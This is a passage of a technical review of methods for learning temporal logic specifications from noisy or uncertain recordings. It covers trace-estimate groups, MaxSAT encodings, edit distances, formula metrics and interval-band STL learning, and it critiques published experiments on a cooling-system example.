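The error bound k is the largest number of single readings assumed wrong in one trace. Every trace within distance k of a recording is a trace estimate, and together these estimates form the recording's group. The paper gives the group for the recording {a}{b} with k = 1:

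| Trace estimate | Error in the recording |
|---|---|
| {a}{b} | none |
| {}{b} | a at step 0 is false |
| {a,b}{b} | b is missing at step 0 |
| {a}{a,b} | a is missing at step 1 |
| {a}{} | b at step 1 is false |

All five estimates count equally. The definition doesn't treat the recording itself as more plausible than a trace with k changes.

### One fitting estimate per group

A formula fits a positive group if at least one estimate satisfies it, and a negative group if at least one estimate violates it. In the server room example, a lost reading turned the positive demonstration P2 into {hot,AC}{}{AC}, which forced an exact learner to reject the true formula, G AC. With k = 1, P2 has seven estimates, which are the recorded trace and the six traces that differ from it in one reading. One of these is the trace that occurred, {hot,AC}{AC}{AC}. It satisfies G AC, so the lost reading no longer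 rules out the true formula.

To allow for wrong labels as well, the method applies the tolerance κ to groups. The learner selects a set P′ of positive estimates and a set N′ of negative ones. A positive demonstration counts as misclassified if P′ contains none of its estimates, or if any of its estimates in P′ violates the formula. A negative demonstration counts as misclassified if N′ contains none of its estimates, or if any of its estimates in N′ satisfies the formula. The group loss is the share of demonstrations that are misclassified, and the task is to find a smallest formula with a group loss of at most κ. By leaving out estimates that don't fit, the learner can reduce the loss to the share of groups with no fitting estimate. With k = 0, each group contains only the recording, and the task is the same as tolerating wrong labels.

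Judging a model by the version of the data that fits it best is an older idea. Hüllermeier (2013), in *Learning from Imprecise and Fuzzy Observations*, proposes it for measurements known only as intervals, and *Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) calls the resulting measure the optimistic superset loss. In Hüllermeier's example, the model is a straight line. Only some choices of values within the intervals lie close to a line, so the fitted line also shows which values are plausible. This depends on the model being restrictive, since a curve that could pass through any set of points would reveal nothing about the true values.

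The opposite choice is to judge a model by its worst case. *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data* (2020) compares uncertain business records with a process model and computes both the best and worst cases. A learner that used the worst case would have to find a model that fits every estimated trace.

### The constraints and the objective

The encoding extends the MaxSAT learner that handles wrong labels. It adds one yes-or-no variable z(v) for each trace estimate v, which is true if the learner selects v.

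| Constraint | Kind |
|---|---|
| The nodes form a valid formula | hard |
| The truth values y follow from the formula, for every estimate | hard |
| If z(v) is true and v is an estimate of a positive demonstration, v satisfies the formula | hard |
| If z(v) is true and v is an estimate of a negative demonstration, v violates the formula | hard |
| The formula contains every proposition that the user requires | hard |
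| In each group, z is true for at least one estimate | soft |

Without the last constraint, the solver could set every z to false and accept any formula. The constraint is soft so that the learner can give up on some groups, at a cost. For a sample of |T| demonstrations, the cost of a demonstration u is

w(u) = (1/|T|) × Π over all v in the group of u of (1 − z(v))

The product is 1 if the learner selects nothing from the group, and 0 otherwise. The solver minimises the group loss, which is the sum of these terms. This is a pseudo-Boolean optimisation problem because the variables are yes-or-no but the objective is a number. A MaxSAT solver could minimise the same sum if each group constraint had a weight of 1/|T|, because each constraint is either satisfied or not.

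The user's list of required propositions follows *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ATLAS. The paper describes a robot that should not get stuck in a dangerous region R. From one good run through regions A and B and one bad run that ends in R, a learner may return A ∧ X(G B), which doesn't mention R. ATLAS lets the user require that R appear in the formula, and Fahim and colleagues adopt only this kind of constraint.

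### How fast the groups grow

A trace with three propositions and six steps contains 18 readings. With N readings, a group contains 1 + N + C(N, 2) + … + C(N, k) traces, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i readings from N. *Minimum size of insertion/deletion/substitution balls* (Pi and Zhang, 2025) gives the general form of this count. Each estimate needs its own truth values, which take 42 variables for a formula of size seven on six steps.

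| Error bound k | Estimates per demonstration | Truth-value variables per demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 42 |
| 1 | 19 | 798 |
| 2 | 172 | 7,224 |
| 4 | 4,048 | 170,016 |

A sample of 20 demonstrations could therefore need 3.4 million of these variables at k = 4. When groups overlap, the encoding saves some work by handling each shared trace only once. But according to a formula that Pi and Zhang cite, two different recordings share at most 2 estimates at k = 1, 36 at k = 2 and 1,668 at k = 4.

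A solver doesn't need the list. *Conformance Checking with Uncertainty via SMT (Extended Version)* (Felli, Gianola et al., 2022) checks business records that can have infinitely many possible versions, for example because a value may lie anywhere in an interval. Its solver describes one version with variables and chooses their values. A formula learner could do the same by giving each reading a variable that is true if the reading was wrong, and allowing at most k of these variables to be true. Whatever the value of k, it would need 18 error variables and 42 truth values per demonstration, plus some constraints to count the errors. This works because the method requires only one fitting estimate per group.

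### Why a single proposition fits every sample

Fahim and colleagues' definition of a group leads to a problem that they do not discuss. Suppose any reading may be wrong and k is at least 1. For any proposition p, the formula p holds on a trace exactly when p is true at step 0. If p is false there in a positive recording, or true there in a negative one, changing that one reading gives an estimate that the formula classifies correctly. The formula p therefore fits every group in every sample.

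A single proposition has zero group loss and no formula is smaller, so a learner that follows the definition exactly will always return one, whatever the demonstrations contain. In the server room, it returns either hot or AC, and even AC requires cooling only at the first step. Unlike Hüllermeier's straight line, a formula that depends on one reading is not restrictive once that reading may be wrong.

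The published encoding is stricter than the definition because each trace has only one variable z. If a trace is an estimate of both a positive and a negative demonstration, the solver can never select it, because the formula would have to be both true and false on it. In the server room, P1 is {AC}{AC}{AC} and N1 is {AC}{}{AC}. They differ in one reading, so each belongs to the other's group and the solver can select neither. But enough other estimates remain for AC and hot to keep a loss of zero.

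This restriction blocks p only when positive and negative demonstrations are very similar. If p is false at step 0 of a positive recording, a single negative recording can make all the positive recording's useful estimates unavailable only if p is true at step 0 of the negative recording and the two differ in at most one other reading. Several negative recordings together can also make those estimates unavailable. To rule out p in a sample of 20 with κ = 0.25, at least six groups would have to lose all their useful estimates, and the same would have to happen for every other proposition.

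When demonstrations are that similar, the restriction can also block correct formulas. Suppose the logger in the server room records only AC, and the sample contains {AC}{AC}{AC} as a positive demonstration and the three possible one-step outages as negative ones. With k = 1, the positive demonstration has four estimates: itself and the three outages. All four also belong to negative groups, so the learner can't select any of them, and every formula has a loss of at least 0.25. Gaglione and colleagues' search is guaranteed to end because some formula always has a loss of zero. In this example, the same search would never end with κ = 0.1, even though all four recordings are correct.

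A second possible safeguard is to restrict errors to a known window. In the experiments by Fahim and colleagues, the errors affect one proposition over a window of one to four steps, although their definition of a group lets any reading change. If an engineer knows that only two readings are in doubt, a group with k = 1 shrinks from 19 estimates to three. The formula p then fails whenever its reading at step 0 is outside the window and disagrees with the labels. But a slightly longer formula can depend on a reading inside the window. If the AC reading at step 3 may be wrong, X X X AC fits every group, because changing that reading is always enough.

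Requiring certain propositions doesn't solve the problem by itself either, because a formula can contain a proposition without depending on it. For example, AC ∧ (AC ∨ Occ) contains Occ but means the same as AC. The next table shows formulas that fit every group under the definition, for traces of at least four steps and k = 1. The true formula of the cooling system, G((hot ∧ Occ) → X AC), has size seven.

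| Restriction | Formula that still fits every group | Size |
|---|---|---|
| none | AC | 1 |
| only AC may be wrong, from step 3 on | X X X AC | 4 |
| AC and Occ required | AC ∧ (AC ∨ Occ) | 4 |
| all three propositions required | AC ∧ (AC ∨ (hot ∨ Occ)) | 6 |
| only AC may be wrong, from step 3 on, and all three propositions required | X X X AC ∧ (X X X AC ∨ (hot ∨ Occ)) | 9 |

With only one of the safeguards, a formula smaller than the true one fits every sample, so the learner can't return the true one. With both, the size of that smaller formula rises above seven. The learner could then return the true formula, but another small formula may still fit the sample.

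A more direct remedy is to penalise every changed reading. Felli and colleagues attach a confidence value to each uncertain event and penalise versions of a record that rely on less trusted values. In the server room, AC needs two changes, in N1 and N2, while G AC needs only one, in P2. The formula hot also needs only one, so five demonstrations aren't enough to choose between hot and G AC. Another positive demonstration with a cool room would raise the penalty for hot to two and leave the penalty for G AC at one. In general, the penalty for a wrong formula grows with the sample, while the true formula needs changes only where an error altered its verdict.

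### Dropped steps and replaced readings

Hamming distance assumes that steps with the same number in the recorded and true traces describe the same moment. Losing a step breaks this assumption. Coding theory, which studies how to recover messages from noisy channels, treats changed symbols and lost symbols separately. Haeupler and Shahrasbi explain in *Synchronization Strings and Codes for Insertions and Deletions* (2021) that deletions and insertions make the sender and receiver disagree about symbols' positions, so the receiver misreads symbols that arrived intact.

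It also matters whether the receiver can see where data was lost. *Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth of a Bit* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) illustrates this with the message 101100. If the channel erases the second and fifth bits but keeps their places, the receiver gets 1?11?0. If it deletes them, the receiver gets 1110 and can't tell where the missing bits were.

Suppose a system alternates between a and b, and the logger misses the first step but still records six steps:

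| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True trace | {a} | {b} | {a} | {b} | {a} | {b} |
| Recording | {b} | {a} | {b} | {a} | {b} | {a} |

One lost step has changed all 12 readings. The true trace belongs to the group only if k is 12, and the group then contains all 4,096 possible traces of this length. If the recording stops after five steps, the group excludes the true trace for every k, because every trace in the group also has five steps.

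A dropped step adds to the distance only where a proposition changes between later steps, so alternation is the worst case. A room that stays cool and empty for an hour gives the same fixed-length recording with or without the dropped step. The method may cope with dropped steps in slowly changing systems, but k would have to account for how often the propositions change as well as how often the logger fails.

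### Edit distance

The natural alternative is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions and deletions that turn one sequence into another. Many versions, including the Levenshtein distance, also count a replacement as one edit. For recordings of fixed length, *On the size distribution of the fixed-length Levenshtein balls with radius one* (2022) uses a variant that counts one deletion plus one insertion as a distance of 1. In this variant, the distance between the alternating trace and its recording is 1 instead of 12.

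The groups of possible traces stay manageable when few steps are missing. With three propositions, each step has eight possible sets. If a six-step run lost one step, 43 traces could have produced the five-step recording. If it lost two, 778 could have produced the four-step recording. Both numbers follow from a formula by Levenshtein, for which Pi and Zhang give a new proof. The recording's content doesn't affect these counts, but it does affect the count when a trace can have both lost and replaced steps. With one lost step and one replaced step, at least 778 traces could have produced a five-step recording.

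A learner can also avoid listing the possible traces by using a Levenshtein automaton, which accepts exactly the sequences within a fixed edit distance of a given one. *Syntax Repair as Language Intersection* (2025) uses such an automaton to repair faulty program code by finding a grammatically valid sequence close to the original. A learner that tests one candidate formula at a time could combine the Levenshtein automaton with one for the formula and check whether any trace within the edit distance satisfies the formula. *Planning to Chronicle* (2020) instead loosens the specification, which describes a sequence of events that a robot must capture. The modified specification accepts sequences within a chosen distance, with different kinds of edit weighted separately.

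Separate edit weights would matter for learning too, because edit distance alone doesn't rule out the one-symbol solution. If the logger may have lost a step anywhere, the learner can add one at the start of a trace. Adding {p} makes p true at step 0, and adding {} makes it false, so the formula p again fits every group.

Numbering the steps avoids most of this. *POLIMON* (Klaedtke, 2024) describes a monitor that uses sequence numbers this way. If it has received events i and i + 2 but not i + 1, it detects the gap. If one step is lost at a known position and there are three propositions, only eight traces are possible instead of 43.

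Neither distance handles a delay in one sensor well. If the AC sensor reports one step late, each recorded period of cooling starts and ends one step late, which usually adds two wrong readings. Edit distance moves whole steps, so it can't shift AC without also shifting hot and Occ. For continuous signals, *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric (full version)* (2015) uses a distance that measures timing and value differences separately. A trace distance that could shift each proposition independently would handle such delays better.

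### The cost of not knowing k

Fahim and colleagues assume that the engineer knows k. Suppose instead that the engineer knows only the error rate, which is again an independent 1% per reading. For traces with three propositions and 15 steps, the choice of k then involves this trade-off:

| Error bound k | Traces with more than k errors | Estimates per demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 46 |
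| 2 | 1.0% | 1,036 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 15,226 |

When a trace has more than k errors, its group doesn't contain the true trace. The tolerance κ can allow for some of these failures. For traces of 100 steps, keeping the share of failures below 5% requires k = 6, and each group then has almost a trillion estimates.

Faults that last for several steps require an even larger k. A cooling sensor that sticks for ten steps can produce ten wrong readings in a row. On a 15-step trace, k = 10 gives each demonstration more than four billion possible traces, most of them with errors scattered over all three sensors. If the engineer assumes instead that one sensor stuck for at most ten consecutive steps, there are at most 18,432 possible traces, even if nobody knows which sensor stuck or when. Describing the suspected fault can therefore give a far smaller group of traces than only limiting the number of errors.

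Setting k high to be safe also has drawbacks. Under the definition, a larger k only adds estimates to each group, so every formula that fitted before still fits, and the smallest fitting formula stays the same size or shrinks. In the published encoding, a larger k also creates more traces that belong to both positive and negative groups, and the learner can't use those traces.

An engineer could estimate k by running a more reliable logger beside the first one in a few test runs and counting the readings that differ in each. But a later demonstration may contain more errors than any of the test runs.

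## What the Hamming-distance method recovers in experiments

In July 2026, Fahim and colleagues published tests of their method on ten small problems, four using the heating and cooling system and six using common LTL patterns. For each problem, they chose a true formula and generated positive and negative traces from it. They then corrupted at most k readings per trace, all of one proposition and within a chosen window of steps. The learners received only the corrupted traces.

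The experiment compared three learners. The first, the MaxSAT learner by Gaglione and colleagues, tolerates wrong labels but treats every reading as correct. The second was the same learner, modified so that the user can require certain propositions to appear in the formula. The third, the new method, also accepts such requirements and needs only one fitting trace estimate per demonstration.

### The heating and cooling cases

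The true formula in all four cases was G((hot ∧ Occ) → X AC), with κ = 0.25 and k = 1. The modified MaxSAT learner had to use AC and Occ.

| Readings at risk | MaxSAT | MaxSAT with required propositions | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC, steps 3–4 | ¬hot U X hot (4.4 s) | G(AC → F Occ) (2.3 s) | G(AC → Occ) (16.7 s) |
| hot, steps 1–4 | F AC ∧ ¬AC (8.2 s) | G(AC → Occ) (0.86 s) | G(AC → Occ) (27.2 s) |
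| Occ, steps 2–3 | X hot (0.09 s) | AC → G Occ (0.8 s) | G(AC → Occ) (6.5 s) |
| Occ, steps 3–4 | F AC ∧ ¬AC (4.4 s) | (F AC) U Occ (0.84 s) | ((F Occ U AC) → AC) → G AC (73.1 s) |

No learner recovered the true formula. In three of the four cases, the new method returned G(AC → Occ), meaning the cooling runs only while the room is occupied. The true formula requires cooling when the room is hot and occupied, with a one-step delay. The learned formula reverses the implication between occupancy and cooling, and omits the temperature and the delay. In the second case, the modified MaxSAT learner returned the same formula about 30 times faster.

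That second case also suggests why G(AC → Occ) fits the demonstrations. The errors there affected only hot, so the readings of AC and Occ were correct, and the formula misclassified at most a quarter of the demonstrations. But only 12% of all five-step traces that satisfy the true formula also satisfy G(AC → Occ). If the positive traces had been chosen at random from those satisfying the true formula and made up half the sample, the loss would have been at least 0.44. The generated system therefore probably tended to cool only occupied rooms, and the learners recovered this tendency instead of the requirement.

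In the last case, the new method's formula has size seven, the same as the true formula, so the solver could have returned the true formula but returned another with an equal or lower loss. This result is also hard to reconcile with the published definition of a group, under which AC ∧ (AC ∨ Occ), of size four, fits every demonstration. Either the groups in the experiment were narrower than the definition allows, or positive and negative groups shared so many estimates that the solver could not use them.

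### The six pattern cases

The six patterns come from the list Gaglione and colleagues used for their benchmark. Here κ ranged from 0.14 to 0.25. The last column shows whether the new method's formula is too weak or too strong.

| True formula | Readings at risk | MaxSAT | MaxSAT with required propositions | New method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(x₁ → G x₀) | x₁, step 1 | ¬x₁ (0.16 s) | x₁ → G x₀ (1.3 s) | G(x₁ → x₀) (4.3 s) | too weak |
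| F x₁ → (¬x₀ U x₁) | x₁, step 3 | x₁ (0.09 s) | (x₀ → x₁) U x₁ (6 s) | ¬x₀ U x₁ (23.5 s) | too strong |
| G ¬x₀ | x₀, step 4 | G x₀ (1.8 s) | ¬x₀ (2 s) | ¬x₀ (7.1 s) | too weak |
| G ¬x₀ ∨ F(x₀ ∧ F x₁) | x₁, step 2 | X x₀ (0.13 s) | x₁ → X x₀ (1.7 s) | (x₁ → x₀) U x₀ (5.2 s) | both |
| F x₀ | x₀, step 3 | x₀ (0.05 s) | x₀ (0.05 s) | x₀ (0.05 s) | too strong |
| F x₁ → (x₀ U x₁) | x₁, steps 3–6 | x₁ (0.03 s) | x₀ U x₁ (1.04 s) | x₀ U x₁ (30.5 s) | too strong |

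The bound k was 4 in the last row and 1 in the others.

The new method did no better than the modified baseline in four of the six cases. The two methods' formulas are identical in three of these. In the fourth, shown in the second row, the formulas are written differently but are equivalent, because until x₁ first holds, x₀ → x₁ can be true only if x₀ is false.

The new method improves on the baseline in the first row. If all five-step traces over x₀ and x₁ count equally, its formula, G(x₁ → x₀), disagrees with the true formula on 13% of them, while the baseline's formula, x₁ → G x₀, disagrees on 41%. By the same calculation, the baseline does slightly better in the fourth row, with 28% disagreement against 32% for the new method.

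Fahim and colleagues say that their method recovered part of the temporal structure in five of the six cases, but the table supports only four, because two of the method's formulas, ¬x₀ and x₀, contain no temporal operator. The formula ¬x₀ is a poor substitute for G ¬x₀. If x₀ means that a robot is in a stairwell, ¬x₀ only requires the robot to start outside it.

### What the design can show

The paper reports one formula and one running time per learner for each case. It reports no repeated trials, sample sizes or trace lengths, so readers can't tell whether a second random sample would have produced the same formulas. The experiments also included no runs on uncorrupted traces. The missing temperature condition may therefore be due to the injected errors, a small or one-sided sample, or a tolerance that let the search stop at size four.

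Other experiments on learning LTL have been larger, including the 148-sample benchmark by Gaglione and colleagues. Roy and Huang ran each of their 36 targets with five random seeds and used an exact search to check whether each result was equivalent to the target. One target was G((a ∧ b) → X c), which is the cooling requirement with different variable names. When their learner compared all remaining candidates, it identified this target in every run. It needed an average of 21 labelled traces for targets of this size. This task was easier because every reading and label was correct and the learner chose most of the traces itself, but the result shows that a learner can recover a formula of this shape from a small number of well-chosen demonstrations.

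Part of the improvement over plain MaxSAT comes from the required propositions. The four MaxSAT formulas for the cooling system each contain a single proposition. Once the user requires AC and Occ, any formula has to relate them somehow, so their presence does not show that the learner found a connection. Hot was not required, and no formula from the modified learner or the new method contains it.

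Zhang and colleagues show how much such constraints can improve the learned formula without any change to the data. From one trace of a program with two processes, an existing learner can return a formula that describes only where the first process starts. Their tool, ATLAS, instead searched for a rule of the form G φ, where φ has no temporal operators and mentions the two critical sections, the parts of the program that must not run at once, as often as possible. It returned the rule that the two sections never run at once. The fair baseline for the new method is therefore the modified MaxSAT learner. The new method improves on it only slightly and mostly takes several times longer to run, up to 87 times in the last cooling case.

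Fahim and colleagues acknowledge that both learners with required propositions reverse the direction of the cooling rule. They still judge the new method's formulas to be logically closer to the truth, though they call the results preliminary. They argue, for example, that G(AC → Occ) rules out cooling before anyone arrives, which G(AC → F Occ) allows. This restriction may save energy, but the true formula permits cooling an empty room. They leave a numerical comparison with the true formulas to future work.

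### The twelve cooling formulas in use

An engineer would learn these formulas to verify a system or synthesize a controller, so a natural test is to consider what would happen if the engineer used them for either task. As before, hot and Occ are inputs, AC is the output, and temperature and occupancy can change in any way.

The analysis below evaluates the formulas over infinite runs. On finite runs, even the true formula would be unrealizable, because the environment could make the last step hot and occupied.

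The twelve results contain eight different formulas. The thermostat in the last column is correct. It starts with the cooling off and turns it on exactly when the room was hot and occupied at the previous step.

| Learned formula | Times returned | Realizable? | A bad controller that satisfies it | Does the correct thermostat pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬hot U X hot | 1 | no | none | no |
| X hot | 1 | no | none | no |
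| (F AC) U Occ | 1 | no | none | no |
| F AC ∧ ¬AC | 2 | yes | cools at step 1 only | no |
| G(AC → F Occ) | 1 | yes | never cools | no |
| G(AC → Occ) | 4 | yes | never cools | no |
| AC → G Occ | 1 | yes | never cools | yes |
| ((F Occ U AC) → AC) → G AC | 1 | yes | cools at step 1 only, if the room is occupied at step 0 | no |

Each of the three unrealizable formulas requires an input to be true at some point. The environment can violate ¬hot U X hot and X hot by keeping the room cool, and (F AC) U Occ by keeping it empty. The other nine results all allow a controller that leaves people in a hot room.

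G(AC → Occ) matters most because the new method returned it three times. A controller that never cools satisfies it, since the condition AC is then never true. A rule of the form "if request, then response" holds on any run without a request, which *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) calls antecedent failure. AC is the controller's own output, so the controller can keep it false. It cannot do this with the condition in the true formula, because the environment decides whether the room is hot and occupied.

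G(AC → Occ) also rejects correct behaviour. On the run {hot,Occ}{AC}, people leave a hot room just before the cooling comes on. The true formula requires the cooling at step 1, but G(AC → Occ) forbids it. No controller can satisfy both formulas, because the environment can always empty the room at that step. A model checker using G(AC → Occ) would therefore reject every correct system.

Some of those violations would be harmless. A controller that cools whenever the room is occupied passes the check, and breaks the true requirement only by failing to cool a room that has just emptied. But a controller that never cools also passes, so passing the check gives an engineer no reason to trust the system.

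For synthesis, an unrealizable formula can be the safer failure, because the tool reports that no controller exists and the engineer has to look at the formula again. For the cooling system, the new method returned no unrealizable formulas, plain MaxSAT returned two, and the modified version returned one. But G(AC → Occ) is realizable, so a synthesis tool accepts it and may return a controller that never cools.

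### Measuring the distance to the true formula

*A Metric for Linear Temporal Logic* (Íncer Romeo, Lohstroh and colleagues, 2018) defines the distance between two formulas as the share of all traces that satisfy exactly one of them. For a limited number of steps, this means counting finite traces with equal weight. *ACoRe* (2023), a tool that resolves conflicts between requirements, also compares specifications by counting satisfying traces.

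Applied to the cooling requirement, the measure gives these distances from the true formula:

| Formula | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(AC → Occ) | 57.3% | 27.6% | 6.2% |
| G(AC → F Occ) | 69.5% | 68.2% | 67.1% |
| X hot | 56.3% | 53.2% | 50.8% |
| hot ∧ ¬hot (never true) | 44.0% | 22.5% | 5.9% |

In the first cooling case, this supports the claim that the new method's formula is closer to the truth than the modified baseline's, but a formula that no trace satisfies is even closer at all three lengths.

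Long random traces almost always break any rule that must hold at every step. Two such rules therefore agree on nearly every trace, because the trace violates both. G(AC → Occ) and the true formula each hold on a zero fraction of infinite traces, so the distance between them is zero. The distance between G AC and G ¬AC is also zero, although one requires permanent cooling and the other forbids it. Íncer Romeo and colleagues note that formulas can have distance zero without being equivalent, and suggest weighting traces unequally as future work.

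Weighting traces by how often the system produces them would make the measure more realistic, but it could still miss a rare hazard. Roy and Huang tested wrong formulas on random runs of simulated environments, such as a taxi and an office robot. Sixty runs exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas. The wrong formulas still undetected after 300 runs disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of 20,000 further runs.

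A single distance also doesn't show how much of the error comes from accepting wrong traces and how much from rejecting correct ones. *Adversarial Specification Mining* (2021), which learns models of software libraries, reports precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of traces from the learned model that the true model accepts, and recall is the share of traces from the true model that the learned model accepts. On five-step traces, G(AC → Occ) has a precision of 22% and a recall of 12%. A random trace satisfies the true formula 44% of the time, so a trace that satisfies the learned formula is half as likely to be correct as a random one.

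Precision matters more than recall for safety, because low precision can let an unsafe system pass the checker, while low recall leads the checker to reject good systems. Even 99% precision does not guarantee safety, because a controller might produce a trace from the remaining 1% on every run. Ruling that out requires the learned formula to imply the true one.

*Metrics for Signal Temporal Logic Formulae* (Madsen, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2018) defines a directed distance that measures how far one signal temporal logic formula is from implying another, and proposes using such metrics to score learned formulas. The distance is the largest gap between a signal allowed by the first formula and the nearest signal allowed by the second. It is zero exactly when the first formula implies the second.

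The same idea applies to LTL with Hamming distance. G(AC → Occ) allows a trace in which the room is always hot and occupied and the cooling never runs. Making that trace satisfy the true formula requires changing one reading per step, and no trace of the same length requires more changes, so by this measure the learned formula is as unsafe as having no requirement.

None of the twelve cooling formulas implies the true one or is implied by it. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2018) point out in *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* that implication cannot rank such pairs. They propose a measure based on Hausdorff dimension, which can distinguish sets of infinite traces even when both have a share of zero. The dimension is about 0.86 for the learned formula G(AC → Occ) and 0.94 for the true formula, where the set of all traces has dimension 1. The learned formula therefore counts as stricter,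 even though it permits a controller that never cools.

The pattern cases look better in this respect. In three of the six, the new method's formula implies the true one, so any system proved to satisfy the learned formula also satisfies the true one. The modified baseline's formula does too in those three cases.

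## Requiring every possible trace to fit

Fahim and colleagues accept a formula if at least one trace estimate per demonstration fits it. In *Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, Baharisangari, Gaglione and colleagues (2021) instead turn each recording of a real-valued signal into a band of possible values and look for a formula that correctly classifies every signal inside the band.

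Fahim and colleagues judge a model by its best case over the possible data, which is known in machine learning as optimistic learning. The band method uses the worst case instead, an approach called pessimistic learning. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) describes both.

### Bands and margins

An interval trajectory, or band, gives the lowest and highest possible values of each signal at each step. In the first cooling example, the measured room temperatures were 26.3, 24.6 and 23.9 °C. If the thermometer is accurate to within half a degree, the band is [25.8, 26.8], [24.1, 25.1], [23.4, 24.4].

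A band contains infinitely many signals, so the learner can't list them. It works with robustness instead, which is the margin by which a signal satisfies or violates a formula. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) explains robustness as how much noise one can add to a signal before the formula's truth value changes. A positive margin means that the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative one means that it violates it. The margin follows from the parts of the formula:

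| Formula | Margin at step i |
|---|---|
| x > c | the value of x at step i, minus c |
| ¬φ | the margin of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two margins |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two margins |
| G φ | the smallest margin of φ from step i onwards |
| F φ | the largest margin of φ from step i onwards |

Over a band, the worst-case margin is the smallest that any signal in the band can have, and the best-case margin is the largest. For the thermometer, they are:

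| Formula | Margin as recorded | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| F(temperature > 25) | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| temperature > 25 at step 1 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| G(temperature > 25) | −1.1 | −1.6 | −0.6 |

Every signal in the band satisfies the F formula and violates the G formula, so half a degree of error can't change either verdict, although the comparison at step 1 could be true or false. A pessimistic learner's formula fits a positive demonstration if the worst-case margin is above zero, and a negative one if the best-case margin is below zero.

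Baharisangari and colleagues compute the worst case of a formula from the worst cases of its parts, so the result can be lower than the formula's true worst case. For example, x > 5 ∨ ¬(x > 5) is true for every x. If x lies in [4, 6], each half has a worst case of −1, so the calculation gives −1 for the whole formula. But the halves reach their worst cases at different values of x, and no single value makes both fail. Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions*, use the same kind of calculation and treat the result as an interval certain to contain the true margin. The calculation never overstates the worst-case margin, but it can make a learner reject a formula that fits.

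### When two bands can be separated

Two bands are separable if, for at least one signal at one step, their intervals don't overlap. If at step 3 the positive band is [7, 9] and the negative band is [1, 5], the formula "x > 6 at step 3", whose threshold is midway between 5 and 7, classifies every trace in both bands correctly. If every positive band is separable from every negative one, joining such comparisons with "and" and "or" gives a formula for the whole sample, as Neider and Gavran's list of differences does for exact traces.

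Baharisangari and colleagues prove that separability is sufficient. It is also necessary for bands of equal length, because bands that overlap everywhere share a signal, and no formula can both accept and reject it.

The paper's example of an inseparable pair has one signal and one step. The positive band is [4, 9], the negative band is [1, 6], and the learner can choose only the threshold c in the rule x > c. The positive band should satisfy the rule, so its worst value is 4 and its margin is 4 − c. The negative band should violate the rule, so its worst value is 6 and its margin is c − 6. Raising c improves the negative band's margin and lowers the positive band's by the same amount. The best compromise is c = 5, where both margins are −1. No threshold separates the bands because they overlap between 4 and 6.

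The learner still returns x > 5 because it is designed to maximize the smallest margin in the sample. It tries formulas of increasing size and stops when this margin reaches a target or the formula reaches a size limit. Unlike the learners that tolerate wrong labels, it has no κ, so one bad demonstration can determine the result. Adding a band of [1, 2] wrongly labeled positive lowers the best threshold to 3.5 and the margin to −2.5, however many correct demonstrations the sample contains.

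### The 2021 experiments

Baharisangari and colleagues generated ten datasets, five of them separable, with up to three bands per class and up to ten steps. The baseline learned from 200 signals drawn at random from each band. For a dataset with 800 sampled signals, they report that the band method took at most a hundredth of the baseline's time.

Sampling also gives a weaker guarantee. The worst case for F(x > c) is a signal that is low at every step. If the baseline draws each of ten values uniformly from its interval, all ten fall in the lower half in about one of every 1,024 sampled signals, so a sample of 200 will usually contain no such signal.

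On the five inseparable datasets, the margins ranged from −0.5 to −10. On the separable ones, they were 2.5, 1.6 and, in three cases, zero. A zero margin means that some possible signal lies exactly on a threshold, so the slightest error beyond the band could misclassify it. Separable bands always allow a formula with a positive margin, so the size limit or the available comparisons probably kept the learner from finding one in those three cases.

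The robot case study used the same ball-pushing robot as Gaglione and colleagues, with bands representing uncertainty about its control policy and surroundings. The learner had to tell the robot's four strategies apart by the change in the ball's speed. All four margins were negative, from −0.35 to −0.848, so none of the learned formulas classified every possible signal correctly. For the third strategy, the formula requires the change to stay above 0.266 m/s from step 1 to step 3, but the worst possible signal is on the wrong side of that threshold by 0.35 m/s, which is more than the threshold.

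The formulas are also simpler than they look. The formula for the first strategy is (x > −0.232) U (x > −0.232), with the U restricted to steps 2 and 3. Under the paper's definition, U requires its left side to hold only from the start of that interval, so the formula requires only that x > −0.232 at step 2.

The experiments measured running time and margins. They did not test whether the learner recovers a known true formula from faulty recordings.

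### Recent work on noisy signals

More recent work on learning STL mostly addresses other kinds of uncertainty. *STLCG++* (2025) uses gradient descent to fit a formula's time limits to noisy signals. In its example, the signals are 1 during a fixed interval of a 20-step recording and 0 otherwise, and the method recovers that interval to within the noise. It takes the form of the formula as given and doesn't model the source of the noise.

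*Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a statistical guarantee. For each new recording, the method returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses, such as 99%. The guarantee requires new recordings to come from the same source as those used for calibration.

The experiments used 2,000 simulated robot trajectories for each of two tasks. When the robot had to put one block in a basket, the learned formula misclassified 0.5% of test trajectories, compared with 1.25% for the same learner without conformal training. When it had to place block A and then block B, the rates were 2.2% and 5.4%. Although the formula for the second task classifies these trajectories well, it is a poor specification for a controller because it only requires block A to stay within a box from step 24 to step 38. A robot could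 satisfy it and leave block B on the table.

In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) allow the trajectories to change between training and use by giving more weight to calibration recordings that resemble the new ones. They assume that the same trajectory would still get the same label. A new sensor fault can break this assumption, because a recording that used to come from a safe run may now come from a dangerous one.

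Both guarantees concern a recording's label, so neither covers errors within the recording the way a band does.

### Both kinds of learning on the same bands

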